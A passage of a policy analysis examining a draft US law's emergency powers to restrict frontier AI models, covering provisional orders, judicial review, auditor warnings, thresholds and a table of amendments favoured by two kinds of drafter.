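5. The final order lapses after 90 days, but the Secretary can renew it repeatedly by making new findings.

A judge can't review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. A shutdown of several weeks, like Anthropic's in the summer, could therefore begin and end without a court examining the evidence. The Secretary doesn't have to prepare a technical assessment until the methods for doing so have been published, and because the Secretary is the one who publishes them, this gives the Secretary a reason not to.

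The same section could also fail through inaction. An auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary doesn't have to reply. The NTSB's warning about the DC-10's cargo door shows the danger of letting the recipient set a warning aside.

The best clause makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It addresses the improvised use of export controls in June. But officials could still restrict a model under another law by giving a different reason, such as espionage.

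The table shows how each drafter might change the text.

| Clause | Drafter worried about premature rules | Drafter worried about late action |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Have the GAO review its first rules after two years | Fund it and pay experts more |
| Imminent risk | Require that the harm be likely within 90 days | Keep the present wording |
| Acceptable risk | Keep the comparison with benefits | Set a maximum chance of catastrophe that no benefit can outweigh |
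| Rules | Delete the open-ended clause | Put basic requirements in the law in case the office is late |
| Thresholds | Raise them automatically by formula | Allow a lower one for 180 days while Congress votes, and drop the revenue test |
| Reports | List every question, and bar the use of answers as evidence except of lying | Add compute, cloud providers and whistleblower protection |
| Auditors | License them for skill and independence, and publish their false alarms | Set a final start date, with government testers as a substitute |
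| Emergency orders | Let a judge review a provisional order within 10 days, and have Congress approve renewals after 180 days | Make the Secretary answer an auditor's warning within three days |
| State laws | Override conflicting laws for three years | Let states go further |
| Expiry | End rules after three years and reporting after seven unless Congress renews them | Exempt the emergency power |

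Many of these changes are compatible. Compute figures would help officials notice a dangerous training run and help a company show that an alarm was false. Both drafters could accept a quick reply to auditors and a quick hearing before a judge, since neither would stop an urgent order from taking effect. Better pay for experts would make both kinds of mistake less likely.

The definition of imminent risk is harder to settle. Requiring harm within 90 days would block orders that rest on distant forecasts, but it would also block an order against a model that might help someone start a year-long weapons project. A possible compromise would let the Secretary act on a distant harm only if waiting would make that harm impossible to prevent, for instance because the developer is about to publish the model's weights. The Secretary would have to explain why a later order would come too late, and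 a judge could test that explanation.
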